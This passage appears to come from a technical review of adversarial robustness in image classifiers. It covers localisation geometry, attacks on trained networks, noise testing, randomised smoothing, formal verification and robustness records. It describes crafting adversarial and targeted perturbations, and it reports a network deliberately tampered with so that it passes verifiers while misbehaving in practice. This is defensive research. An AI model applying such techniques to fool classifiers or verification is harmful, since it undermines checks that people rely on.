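- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

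They first measured how localised each class is. They put a box around all the pictures of a class, with its sides along the directions in which the pictures vary most and least, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ). In VegSeed, the average side shrinks from about 0.45 for 32-by-32 images to 0.05 for 96-by-96. The table gives the average λ of a class, and its last column gives λ for a box around the whole image set.

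| Image set | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 | Whole set, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

The volume would shrink exponentially with n even if λ stayed constant, and because λ rises, it shrinks faster still. The cube theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for these images, because it can guarantee adversarial examples only when the per-pixel error is above roughly λ/π. For VegSeed, that threshold is 0.25 at the smallest size and 0.93 at the largest. A per-pixel error of 0.93 means turning nearly every value from black to white or from white to black, while successful attacks on real networks need an error of less than 0.001.

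### What the boxes can show

A high λ could simply mean that neighbouring pixels are alike. If we enlarge a picture by copying each pixel exactly, the box has no width in the new directions, so its volume is zero, but the classes are no easier to tell apart at a given per-pixel error.

The size of the measured rise fits this explanation. At 32 by 32, the VegSeed pictures have a λ of 0.80. Replacing each pixel with a block of nine stretches the box threefold in the original directions and adds eight new directions for each old one. If the pictures vary by about 0.037 in each new direction, or nine of the 255 grey steps, λ rises to the measured 2.91. Slight differences between neighbouring pixels would be enough to produce the whole increase, even if those differences were unrelated to the kind of seed.

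The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. At 96 by 96, a box around all the VegSeed classes together has a λ of 2.31, which is 79% of the average for a single class. The share is 82% for Food-30 and 91% for ResynthDB. Most of the localisation is therefore common to all the pictures in a set and doesn't separate one class from another.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives more evidence of redundancy. It measures a class's dimension with the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances in all directions, divided by the sum of their squares. The ratio is n if the data vary equally in n directions, and much less if a few directions dominate. Natural image classes had about 10 dimensions in CIFAR-10 and about 20 in ImageNet, although an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values.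 This suggests that extra pixels add few major directions of variation. Photographs may still vary in more than 20 ways, because the measure nearly ignores directions with little variance.

The boxes also have a statistical problem. A box has no volume unless there are more pictures than dimensions, and a 96-by-96 picture has 27,648 values. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. With barely more pictures than dimensions, the pictures will vary very little in some directions just by chance, and the method finds those directions. This alone would raise λ by roughly 0.4 between the smallest and largest sizes for independent, normally distributed data, and probably by more for 100 versions of each photograph. The researchers describe the extra versions as a numerical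 device, not a faithful sample of the class.

Correcting λ by 0.4, or even by 1, would still leave the cube theorem without any guarantee at the sizes of real attacks. But the boxes can't show that a robust classifier exists, because that depends on the distance between classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge this and consider that distance generally intractable to assess for real images.

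### 192 networks under attack

Since theory couldn't settle the matter, they attacked real networks. They used images with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. They trained four versions of each design: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, one with JPEG compression of the input and one with a program that removes noise from the input. Repeating this for each image size on three image sets gave 192 networks.

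For each network, they found the per-pixel error at which the attack caused the network to misclassify 90% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. The table shows this error for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, with the corresponding perturbation lengths.

| Image set | Per-pixel error at 64 × 64 (millionths) | Per-pixel error at 400 × 400 (millionths) | Length at 64 × 64 | Length at 400 × 400 |
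|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 43 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 316 | 57 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

As the images grew from 12,288 to 480,000 input values, the per-pixel error fell about 6-fold for Food-30, 15-fold for VegSeed and 23-fold for ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension increases. But the number of input values grew 39-fold, more than the per-pixel error fell, so the perturbation length rose in all three image sets. If an attacker is limited to perturbations of a fixed length, the networks for larger images are more robust.

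The results for all three image sets fall between two predictions. If extra pixels merely repeated the old ones and the networks were as good as possible, the per-pixel error would stay the same and the length would grow 6.25-fold. If trained networks behaved like networks with random weights, the length would stay the same and the per-pixel error would fall 39-fold. Food-30 is about midway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and ResynthDB is much closer to the random-weight prediction. The traces that an image generator leaves are presumably faint, and a classifier that depends on faint patterns is easy to fool.

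Per-pixel error is the better measure if the attacker wants to hide the change from people. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore let the permitted length of the change grow with √n, which keeps it in proportion to the picture. If anything, this understates how much change an attacker can hide in a large picture. On a screen of fixed size, the eye blends more of the smaller pixels together, so fine noise with the same per-pixel error is harder to see. By this measure, networks that took larger pictures were more vulnerable in these experiments.

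### Why extra pixels need not be dangerous

The averaging argument for enlarged digits also works for photographs. Suppose a defender shrinks 256-by-256-pixel food photographs by averaging each 4-by-4 block, then gives them to the most robust 64-by-64 network. An attacker would need a per-pixel error of about 316 millionths to fool the network on 90% of the pictures, provided it is equally robust on pictures shrunk this way. The best network that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained directly on 256-by-256 pictures withstood only 87 millionths.

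Adding pixels therefore can't lower the robust accuracy that is possible at a given per-pixel error, because a classifier can always average the extra detail away. Averaging has a drawback, since the networks for small pictures were usually less accurate on unaltered images. Designers who want to use fine detail have to accept whatever vulnerability comes with it, but that vulnerability isn't geometrically inevitable.

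Part of the measured fall may come from how the networks were trained. In adversarial training, the attack took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If the step size is the length of each step, as is usual for this attack, no training attack could move an image a distance of more than 2. That is a per-pixel error of 326 millionths for the smallest images but only 8 millionths for the largest, so the networks for large images were trained against attacks that were much weaker per pixel. This can't explain the whole fall, because the per-pixel error for an undefended ResNet-50 on Food-30 also fell almost eightfold.

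The CLIP networks resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so they always receive the same number of values. Yet on VegSeed, without a defence, the per-pixel error needed to fool them was a tenth as large for the largest pictures as for the smallest. The number of values reaching the network can't explain this difference. The large pictures contain finer detail, and an attacker who changes them before resizing can also make finer changes.

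### Choosing the wrong answer

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "pizza", instead of any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. They assume that the classifier gives each label at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube, however many dimensions it has. The points within √(ln(1/V₀)/π) of the target region then cover at least half of the cube, so the usual argument applies from there. With 1,000 labels that each cover an equal share, this extra distance is only 1.5. If the attacker's per-pixel error is fixed, the permitted length grows with √n, so the extra distance becomes negligible.

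In the experiments, targeted attacks on the smallest images needed 3.5 to 3.8 times the per-pixel error of untargeted ones, averaged over the target labels. For the largest images, the ratio fell to 2.3 on VegSeed and 2.6 on Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell at first but then rose to 3.9, a rise the researchers attribute to numerical fluctuations in very small changes. For the hardest target label, the ratio at the largest size was between 3.2 and 6.5. Targeted attacks remained practical for every combination of original and target label.

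The attacks work, but the theorem doesn't explain why. It requires the peak density of each class to stay bounded as the dimension grows, which the researchers' own boxes contradict. The assumption about V₀ is also doubtful, because a network could classify photographs well and still give the same label to almost all the random noise that fills the cube. The lengths don't follow the theorem either. With 30 equal regions, the theorem allows an extra length of 1.0, but on Food-30 the extra length rose from 1.7 to 3.2.

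### What would settle the dispute

Finding a classifier that kept nearly all its accuracy under attack would prove that robust classification of real images is possible. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because the training methods may be the problem.

Salvatore and colleagues propose measuring the network as well as the data. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class, then repeated this many times to sample that class's region. The resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for a standard CIFAR-10 network and in over 130,000 of 150,528 for an ImageNet network. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions, down to about 250 dimensions. The researchers argue that a standard network's class regions fill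 so much of the space that every picture is close to all of them.

However, the dimension isn't independent evidence of this closeness. The search stops as soon as the network's confidence is high enough, so if a tiny change is enough, the pictures it produces are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. A high dimension may therefore be partly a result of the vulnerability it is meant to explain.

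A more direct test would measure how the distance from a photograph to the nearest photograph of another class shrinks as the collection grows. The distance should keep shrinking if there is no gap between the classes, and level off if there is one. In a class with d dimensions, the distance to the nearest of M random pictures shrinks roughly in proportion to M^(−1/d). With 20 dimensions and no gap, going from the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 to 5 billion photographs would cut the distance by 44%. People would need to check the labels of only the closest pairs, and researchers could repeat the test at several resolutions, using per-pixel error. The test depends on the true dimension being low, though, because with 200 dimensions the same increase would cut the distance by only 6%, which would be hard to tell from levelling off.

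## Dispute two: can tests reveal the vulnerability?

The owner of a classifier wants to know how far its decision boundary is from the inputs it will receive. The easiest test is to add random noise to some inputs and count the wrong answers. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton and colleagues, who also worked on stealth edits, argue that this test misleads in high dimension because a classifier can withstand large random changes and still fail under much smaller, deliberately chosen ones. They call this the paradox of apparent stability, and they extend the criticism to defences built on random noise. One of these defences, randomised smoothing, comes with a mathematical guarantee, so the criticism and the guarantee can both be right only if they concern different uses of noise.

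### One point near a flat boundary

Suppose an input x lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. A tester adds random changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around x, where δ is larger than ε. The noisy inputs that cross the boundary fill a cap of this ball. Every point in the cap is within √(δ² − ε²) of the place where the boundary comes closest to x, and all of them are on the far side, so the cap fits inside half a ball of that smaller radius. Comparing volumes gives

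probability that a random change alters the answer ≤ ½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

If the noise is up to ten times as long as the shortest successful attack, the term in brackets is 0.99. The probability that a noisy copy causes an error is then at most one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, and below 10⁻³²⁸ for a photograph with 150,528 values. The number of noisy copies a tester needs to find an error grows exponentially with n.

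This exponential growth depends on keeping the length of the noise fixed as n increases. If every input value instead receives noise of a fixed size, the total length grows with √n, and the part pointing towards the boundary doesn't shrink.

### From one point to whole classes

Sutton and colleagues consider two classes, each spread through a ball of radius 1, and a classifier with a flat boundary halfway between the balls' centres, which are 2ε apart. For ε = 0.1, the centres are a tenth of a ball's width apart. Yet if the classes fill the balls evenly in 3,072 dimensions, the classifier is wrong on at most one input in ten million, because in that many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. For the same reason, all but one input in ten million are within 0.2 of the boundary, but random noise of length 0.5 causes an error at most 0.1% of the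 time.

An attacker can find this boundary by following the gradient of the loss. A change that pushes one member of a class more than 0.2 past the boundary will almost certainly push another randomly chosen member across it too.

A more general version of the theorem allows any distribution of data and a boundary that rises and falls around a plane with a slope of at most L. Noise of length δ moves an input almost entirely parallel to the plane, and over that distance the boundary can come closer to the input by up to Lδ. The theorem therefore guarantees that errors are rare only if most inputs are farther than Lδ from the plane. If the noise is ten times as long as a typical input's distance from the plane, L must be below a tenth, which is a strong condition for a trained network.

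The paradox disappears if typical inputs lie almost on the boundary. To show this, the researchers cut a ball in half and assign each half to one class, so the cut is the boundary. A typical point is then about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random step also moves it about 1/√n towards or away from the boundary, so the two distances stay in proportion as n grows. Noise of length 0.5 changes the answer on about 15% of points, whether n is a thousand or a million. Moving each half back from the boundary by 0.1 reduces this to less than 10⁻²⁷ in 3,072 dimensions. The margin that protects inputs against the smallest attacks therefore also prevents random-noise tests from revealing their vulnerability to slightly larger ones.

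### What trained networks did

To measure the effect, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, in Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and in part of a German collection of traffic signs. They also used two pretrained ImageNet networks. For each correctly classified picture, they computed the direction that most increases the loss and looked for the shortest step in that direction, up to a length of 5, that changed the network's answer. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each picture they had found an attack for, and counted the picture as a failure if any of these changes fooled the network.

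| Test pictures | Open to attack | Of these, fail under noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

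The figures for the first three collections are medians over several two-class problems (nine for CIFAR-10). When the noise was five times as long as the attack, about 97% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures passed all 2,000 trials. The pictures that failed usually did so in only a few trials. At ten times the attack's length, 83 of the 2,000 changes to one picture of a cat fooled the network, and only four did for one picture of an aeroplane. A tester who tried ten noisy copies of either picture would probably have seen no errors.

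The flat-boundary formula's predictions are nevertheless badly wrong. At ten times the length, it predicts that at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 pictures will fail in 2,000 trials, but 40.57% did. For ResNet50, it predicts essentially no failures.

Part of the discrepancy may arise because the attack searched along a single direction, so the length it found is only an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a CIFAR-10 picture has an even chance of failing at ten times the length found when its true distance is 61% of that length. For an even chance at five times the length, the true distance must be 31% of it, and at twice the length, 12%. The measurements would therefore make sense if the attack overshot by these amounts for roughly 40%, 2.6% and 0.2% of pictures respectively, which is believable for such a simple search. The same explanation is harder to believe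 for ResNet50, because the true distance would have to be less than a tenth of the length found for 2.5% of pictures. Some of these pictures may have been so close to the boundary that the search, which moved in steps of about 0.02, went well past it.

Curved boundaries are the other likely cause, and the nine CIFAR-10 problems give some evidence for them. If the boundaries were flat, the failure rate would depend only on the ratio between the length of the noise and the distance to the boundary. But in the three problems where the average attack was shorter than 0.7, fewer than 7% of the pictures failed when the noise was ten times as long as the attack. In the other six, where the average attack was 0.77 to 1.41, between 17% and 45% failed. Noise ten times as long as an attack of 1.25 changes a typical pixel value by 0.23, almost a quarter of the range from black to white. Over such distances,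 a boundary that looks flat from close up can bend considerably. However, a search that overshoots more on some problems than on others would produce the same pattern, and only a stronger attack on the same networks could distinguish the two explanations.

Noise was no better as a training method. Training with random changes of up to 1 in every pixel value cut accuracy on aeroplanes and cars from 96% to 84%, and cut the share of correctly classified pictures open to attack only from 87% to 74%. For birds and cats, accuracy fell from 85% to 76%, and the share open to attack rose slightly.

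### Certifying with noise

Randomised smoothing also trains a network on noisy pictures, but it keeps adding noise when the network is in use, and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each picture x. It adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The result is a smoothed classifier built on top of the original network.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how robust the smoothed classifier must be. Suppose the network answers "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies, and an attacker shifts x by a length r. This shifts the whole cloud of copies by r. The attacker does best if the "cat" region is a half-space whose flat edge is perpendicular to the shift, because no other region holding 99% of the original cloud loses as much of it. Even then, the edge starts 2.33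 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, so "cat" keeps its majority as long as r is less than 2.33σ. In general, if the top answer has probability at least p and every other answer has probability at most q, no change shorter than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity stays with probability p. The proof needs no assumption about the network, and without one nobody can improve the bound, since a network with a flat boundary can fail just beyond it.

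Both sides start from the same flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues show that it is hard to find a noisy copy that crosses it. Cohen and colleagues don't need to find one, because their certificate uses a long run of copies with the same answer as evidence. They also use far longer noise. With σ = 0.25, the noise on an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 97, while the certified length in the example above is 0.58. At a fixed σ, the number of copies needed depends on the certified length divided by σ, not on the dimension. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the certificate reaches 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence. Reaching 6σ would take about seven billion copies.

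The criticism that noise-based defences need exponentially many samples therefore applies to using noise of moderate length to find an ordinary network's weak points, but not to randomised smoothing as its designers use it. A smoothing certificate doesn't protect an owner who deploys the original network without the vote, because that network may still fail a tiny step away from x.

Even with the vote, an attacker can still make the classifier abstain without going beyond the certified distance. In practice the classifier abstains when the vote is too close to call, and an attacker can push the leading answer down to a bare majority. Certificates are also slow to compute. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while an ordinary prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

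### How dimension limits smoothing

The dimension n still affects the σ required. The formula certifies the length of a perturbation, so σ has to grow with √n to certify the same per-pixel error in a larger picture. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can, because larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 picture produces a 56-by-56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so the larger picture can tolerate four times the σ before its content is lost.

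This works only for content that survives the averaging. Under the usual limit of 8 grey steps per value, a change to a photograph with 150,528 values can have a length of 12.2. A certificate based on 100,000 copies would then need a σ of at least 3.2, over three times the full range from black to white. Averaging 7-by-7 blocks would reduce that noise to 0.46 but leave a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels. The accuracy of the 2019 networks on ImageNet had already fallen to 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

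Smoothing therefore has the same trade-off as any classifier that averages out extra pixels. Even in high dimensions, it can certify predictions that rely on coarse features, but it gives little protection to classes that differ only in fine detail.

### Two networks that agree on every test input

Most owners test a network on clean examples set aside for the purpose. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs classification tasks where owners cannot tell from a perfect score on such examples whether the network is robust.

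In these tasks, half of the inputs are corners of a small cube in n dimensions, each equally likely, and are correctly labelled "yes". The other half lie outside a larger cube around the first and are correctly labelled "no". One network outputs "yes" exactly when an input is inside the small cube or on its surface. It classifies all the data correctly, but every "yes" input is on its decision boundary. Even a tiny random nudge changes the output unless all n coordinates move inwards, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Among 10,000 examples, at least 48% will almost certainly be unstable in this way.

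A second network of the same size draws its boundary midway between the two cubes. It also classifies all the data correctly, and it withstands any change up to nearly half the guaranteed distance between the classes. The two networks have identical weights, and their thresholds differ by an amount that can be arbitrarily small. Both have zero loss on any training or test set, so a training method based only on the loss can't select for the robust one. Penalising large weights doesn't help either, because the weights are the same. In the 2021 theorem about networks of a fixed size, the stable network had a different size, so the instability could be attributed to an unsuitable design. That explanation doesn't apply here, because a network of the same design is robust.

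This part of the theorem shows that testing on clean examples is not enough, but testers could still detect the instability easily. A single noisy copy of each test input would expose the fragile network almost every time.

In the last part of the theorem, a few of the corners are moved outwards until they lie exactly on the robust network's boundary. If the test set contains none of these moved corners, the network is provably stable around every test input but unstable at the moved corners. When one input in a million is a moved corner, a test set of 10,000 contains none of them with 99% probability. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the owner would have to certify exponentially many inputs to minimise the risk.

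That many tests are necessary only if the owner wants to test every corner. An ordinary random sample is enough to put an upper limit on how common unstable inputs are. If 10,000 random inputs all turn out to be stable, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of future inputs from the same source are unstable. This limit doesn't protect against someone who can choose the input, as in a stealth attack, where the trigger lies outside the owner's verification set. It also may not hold if the source of the inputs changes. For the robust network, the paper also constructs another task on which the network is correct everywhere but unstable on about half of the data.

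The theorem covers networks with at least 2n units in the first hidden layer and a final step that forces a yes-or-no answer. Its data are artificial, since no collection of photographs has half its images exactly on a decision boundary. The theorem also doesn't show that training would produce the fragile network. It is useful as a counterexample to the idea that accuracy on held-out data, however high, can replace measuring robustness.

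### Proving a whole neighbourhood safe

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. The user picks an input and a limit on how much each value may change, which together define a box of permitted inputs. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

The simplest method starts with the range of permitted values for each input and computes lower and upper bounds on the output of each unit, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the lower bound for the right class is above the upper bound for every other class, no permitted change can alter the classification. The method treats the units of a layer as if they could all reach their extremes together, which they usually can't, so the bounds become too loose and the proof fails for many inputs that are safe.

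Leading verifiers use linear bounds instead of plain intervals to track how each unit depends on the input. When these bounds are still too loose, the verifiers pick a ReLU unit that could be either active or inactive and treat the two cases separately. They keep splitting until they have proved every case or found an adversarial example. Each split can double the number of cases, so the running time may grow exponentially.

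Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks in the main part of the competition, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, a verifier built by "vibe coding", in which an AI model writes the code on request, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of tasks.

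| Tasks | Input values | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of simple controllers in every possible state | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures, networks with up to 19 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Hard cases from networks trained to be provable | 3,072 or 12,288 | 38 of 60 |

The organisers of the two picture sets had removed or limited the easy cases, so verifiers would settle a larger share of cases on ordinary pictures. The table also shows that a verifier can cover every state a controller may meet when there are only a handful of input values, but with thousands it covers only a small box around one chosen picture. Pictures that nobody has verified may still lie next to the boundary, like the moved corners.

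Computing time is the more immediate limit. For the last set in the table, its designers first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks, allowing 1,000 seconds per picture, and it ran out of time on 5% of them. A wider CIFAR-10 network was slightly more accurate on clean pictures than its narrower counterpart, but its timeout rate was 14% rather than 7%. The competition also included vision transformers, a design common in modern image models, but only small ones with two or three layers.

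### The network on paper and the network in use

A verifier's proof normally concerns a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer rounds after every step, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the processor, the software and the number of pictures processed at once. Verifiers allow for rounding so that their bounds contain the exact result, but those bounds may not contain every result that a particular machine might produce.

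Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier that is correct for a network computed with exact arithmetic can still be wrong about the same network as it runs in practice. They also tampered with a digit-reading network so that it could behave normally under one kind of arithmetic and give wrong answers under another. Every verifier they tested, including the main method behind α,β-CROWN, missed the tampering in at least one case.

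Someone built these failures in deliberately, so they are weak evidence of how often rounding would invalidate a proof for a network that nobody has tampered with. In such a network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal. The deliberate failures are serious if the network's supplier is the attacker, because the proof may then hold for the theoretical network while the installed one behaves differently. Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could prevent this mismatch by following the exact order and precision of the machine's arithmetic, but this works only if the machine always calculates in the same order, and many don't.

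The competition ran into a mild form of the same problem. Some counterexamples were so close to the boundary that they worked in the verifier's arithmetic but not in the organisers'. Ladner and colleagues chose one software version as the reference. They gave full points for counterexamples that missed by no more than 0.0001, but did not count them as evidence against another verifier's proof. They acknowledge that for such borderline inputs, the right answer depends on the software that runs the network.

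## Dispute three: how robust have networks become, and what holds them back?

If geometry alone made networks vulnerable, robust accuracy would rise to a ceiling set by the data and stay there, however people trained them. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans put that ceiling at about 82% when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255. If training is at fault, better training should keep raising robust accuracy. The best network reached 66% in 2021, and the record is now about 75%.

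### Training on attacked pictures

Most of this progress builds on adversarial training, which Madry and co-workers put into its standard form in 2017. Each round has two steps:

1. The program attacks a batch of training pictures. It gives each picture a small random change, moves every value a step in the direction that raises the network's loss, and pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. It usually repeats this ten times.
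2. It adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, keeping their original labels.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that such a round takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

Nobody can check every change within the limit, so researchers measure robust accuracy against particular attacks, and a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. In 2020 Croce and Hein put together AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two follow the slope of the loss, using different loss functions. The third looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that push the network towards an error. It uses only the network's outputs, so it can catch defences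 that merely hide the slope. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), which surveys the field, reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks and that many of the published figures were over ten percentage points too high.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also accepts lower accuracy figures from people who design an attack for a particular defence.

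### The record

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The MeanSparse networks (Amini et al., 2024) held first place for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A different design, from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025), came close on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the AdvXL network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) did much better than the leaderboard's best.

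| Image set | Largest change per value | Network | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | MeanSparse | 2024 | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | MeanSparse | 2024 | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | MeanSparse | 2024 | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | AdvXL | 2024 | 71.0% |

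The CIFAR-10 robustness record has hardly moved since 2024, but this is weak evidence that robustness has reached a limit. As of July 2026, the newest entry on the leaderboard was from 2024, so researchers may have stopped competing.

AdvXL has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion images from the web. To save computation, most of the training used small images and one-step attacks, and only the final stage used full-size images and three-step attacks. In a trial on a smaller network, halving the image width in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

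Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the MeanSparse network classifies 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary network gets 99.5%. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. Part of the gap comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

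All these figures also assume that the attacker respects the stated limit. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 defended networks. In the worst case, the networks did worse than random guessing.

### What more data and computing would buy

Wu and colleagues varied the training pictures but kept the task the same. Under an attack somewhat weaker than AutoAttack, a network trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set had a robust accuracy of 57%. When nine tenths of the training pictures came from an image generator, robust accuracy rose to 74%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 77% to 94%. The generator had learned from CIFAR-10, so this added no new photographs of the classes. The 17-point gain in robust accuracy suggests that the first network was limited by poor learning rather than by the geometry of the data.

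Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far such gains can go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas of the form

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants found from the experiments. The second and third terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. The first term, E, is a floor that no amount of scale removes, although better generated pictures lower it.

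The formulas suggested that earlier record-holders were too large for the amount of data they had seen. With the same training budget, a network with 79 million parameters then beat one with 267 million by about one percentage point. With more computing, the group set its record of 73.7%.

The long-range forecast is much bleaker, with robust accuracy levelling off at about 90% even if the generated pictures are perfect. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record run. On 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024, it would take about 3,000 years.

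This forecast extrapolates the data across almost nine orders of magnitude, and the plateau depends on the choice of formula. The researchers also fitted a plain power law, which has no floor. For one of their better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, so it falls below the floors of the other two formulas (0.55 and 0.56) long before 10³⁰. The experiments can't yet show which curve holds at the scale of the forecast. The forecast also assumes that the training method stays the same.

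*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for text. It trained spam filters built on language models of different sizes to resist an attack that swaps words or parts of words. The computing needed to push the attack's success rate below 10% grew only as the 0.6th power of model size. As a share of the computing used for pretraining, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. But training against a weaker attack did not reach the target at any size. The result also doesn't carry over directly to images, where an attacker can change every value a little.

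### Pictures that people misread too

The network that set the 73.7% record failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the attacked versions of these to three members of their own team, who labelled about 64% correctly on average. If people got all the other pictures right, their overall score would be about 90%, which matches the plateau in the forecast.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The attack targeted the network, not the three people, so 90% doesn't measure human robustness. The figure also depends on which network the attack targets, because attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. The three people also misread more than a tenth of these pictures before the attack, which accounts for about a third of the missing ten points.

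The study does show that some of the benchmark's attacked pictures are unfair tests. The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 attacked pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid ones, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. RobustBench counts these as failures because it compares the network's answer with the original picture's label. Under the error-region definition they are not errors, because the network's answer matches the one most people gave.

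These pictures are also a problem for the view that the classes are well separated. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes are separated by almost seven times the permitted change. Yet a change within the limit can sometimes make people see a different class in a picture. The distances between existing photographs therefore overstate the gap between classes.

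Invalid pictures and ordinary mistakes explain only part of the failures, though. The network misclassified 632 of the test pictures without any attack. Even if none of those are among the 727 invalid ones, 1,270 failures remain, nearly half of the total. The network classified these pictures correctly before the attack, and a person could still read them afterwards.

### How far a network's classes spread

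Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli attribute limited robustness to the size of the networks' class regions, which they call perceptual manifolds. Each region contains every input that the network confidently assigns to a class. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, these regions have an estimated dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, based on the participation ratio, compared with about 10 for photographs.

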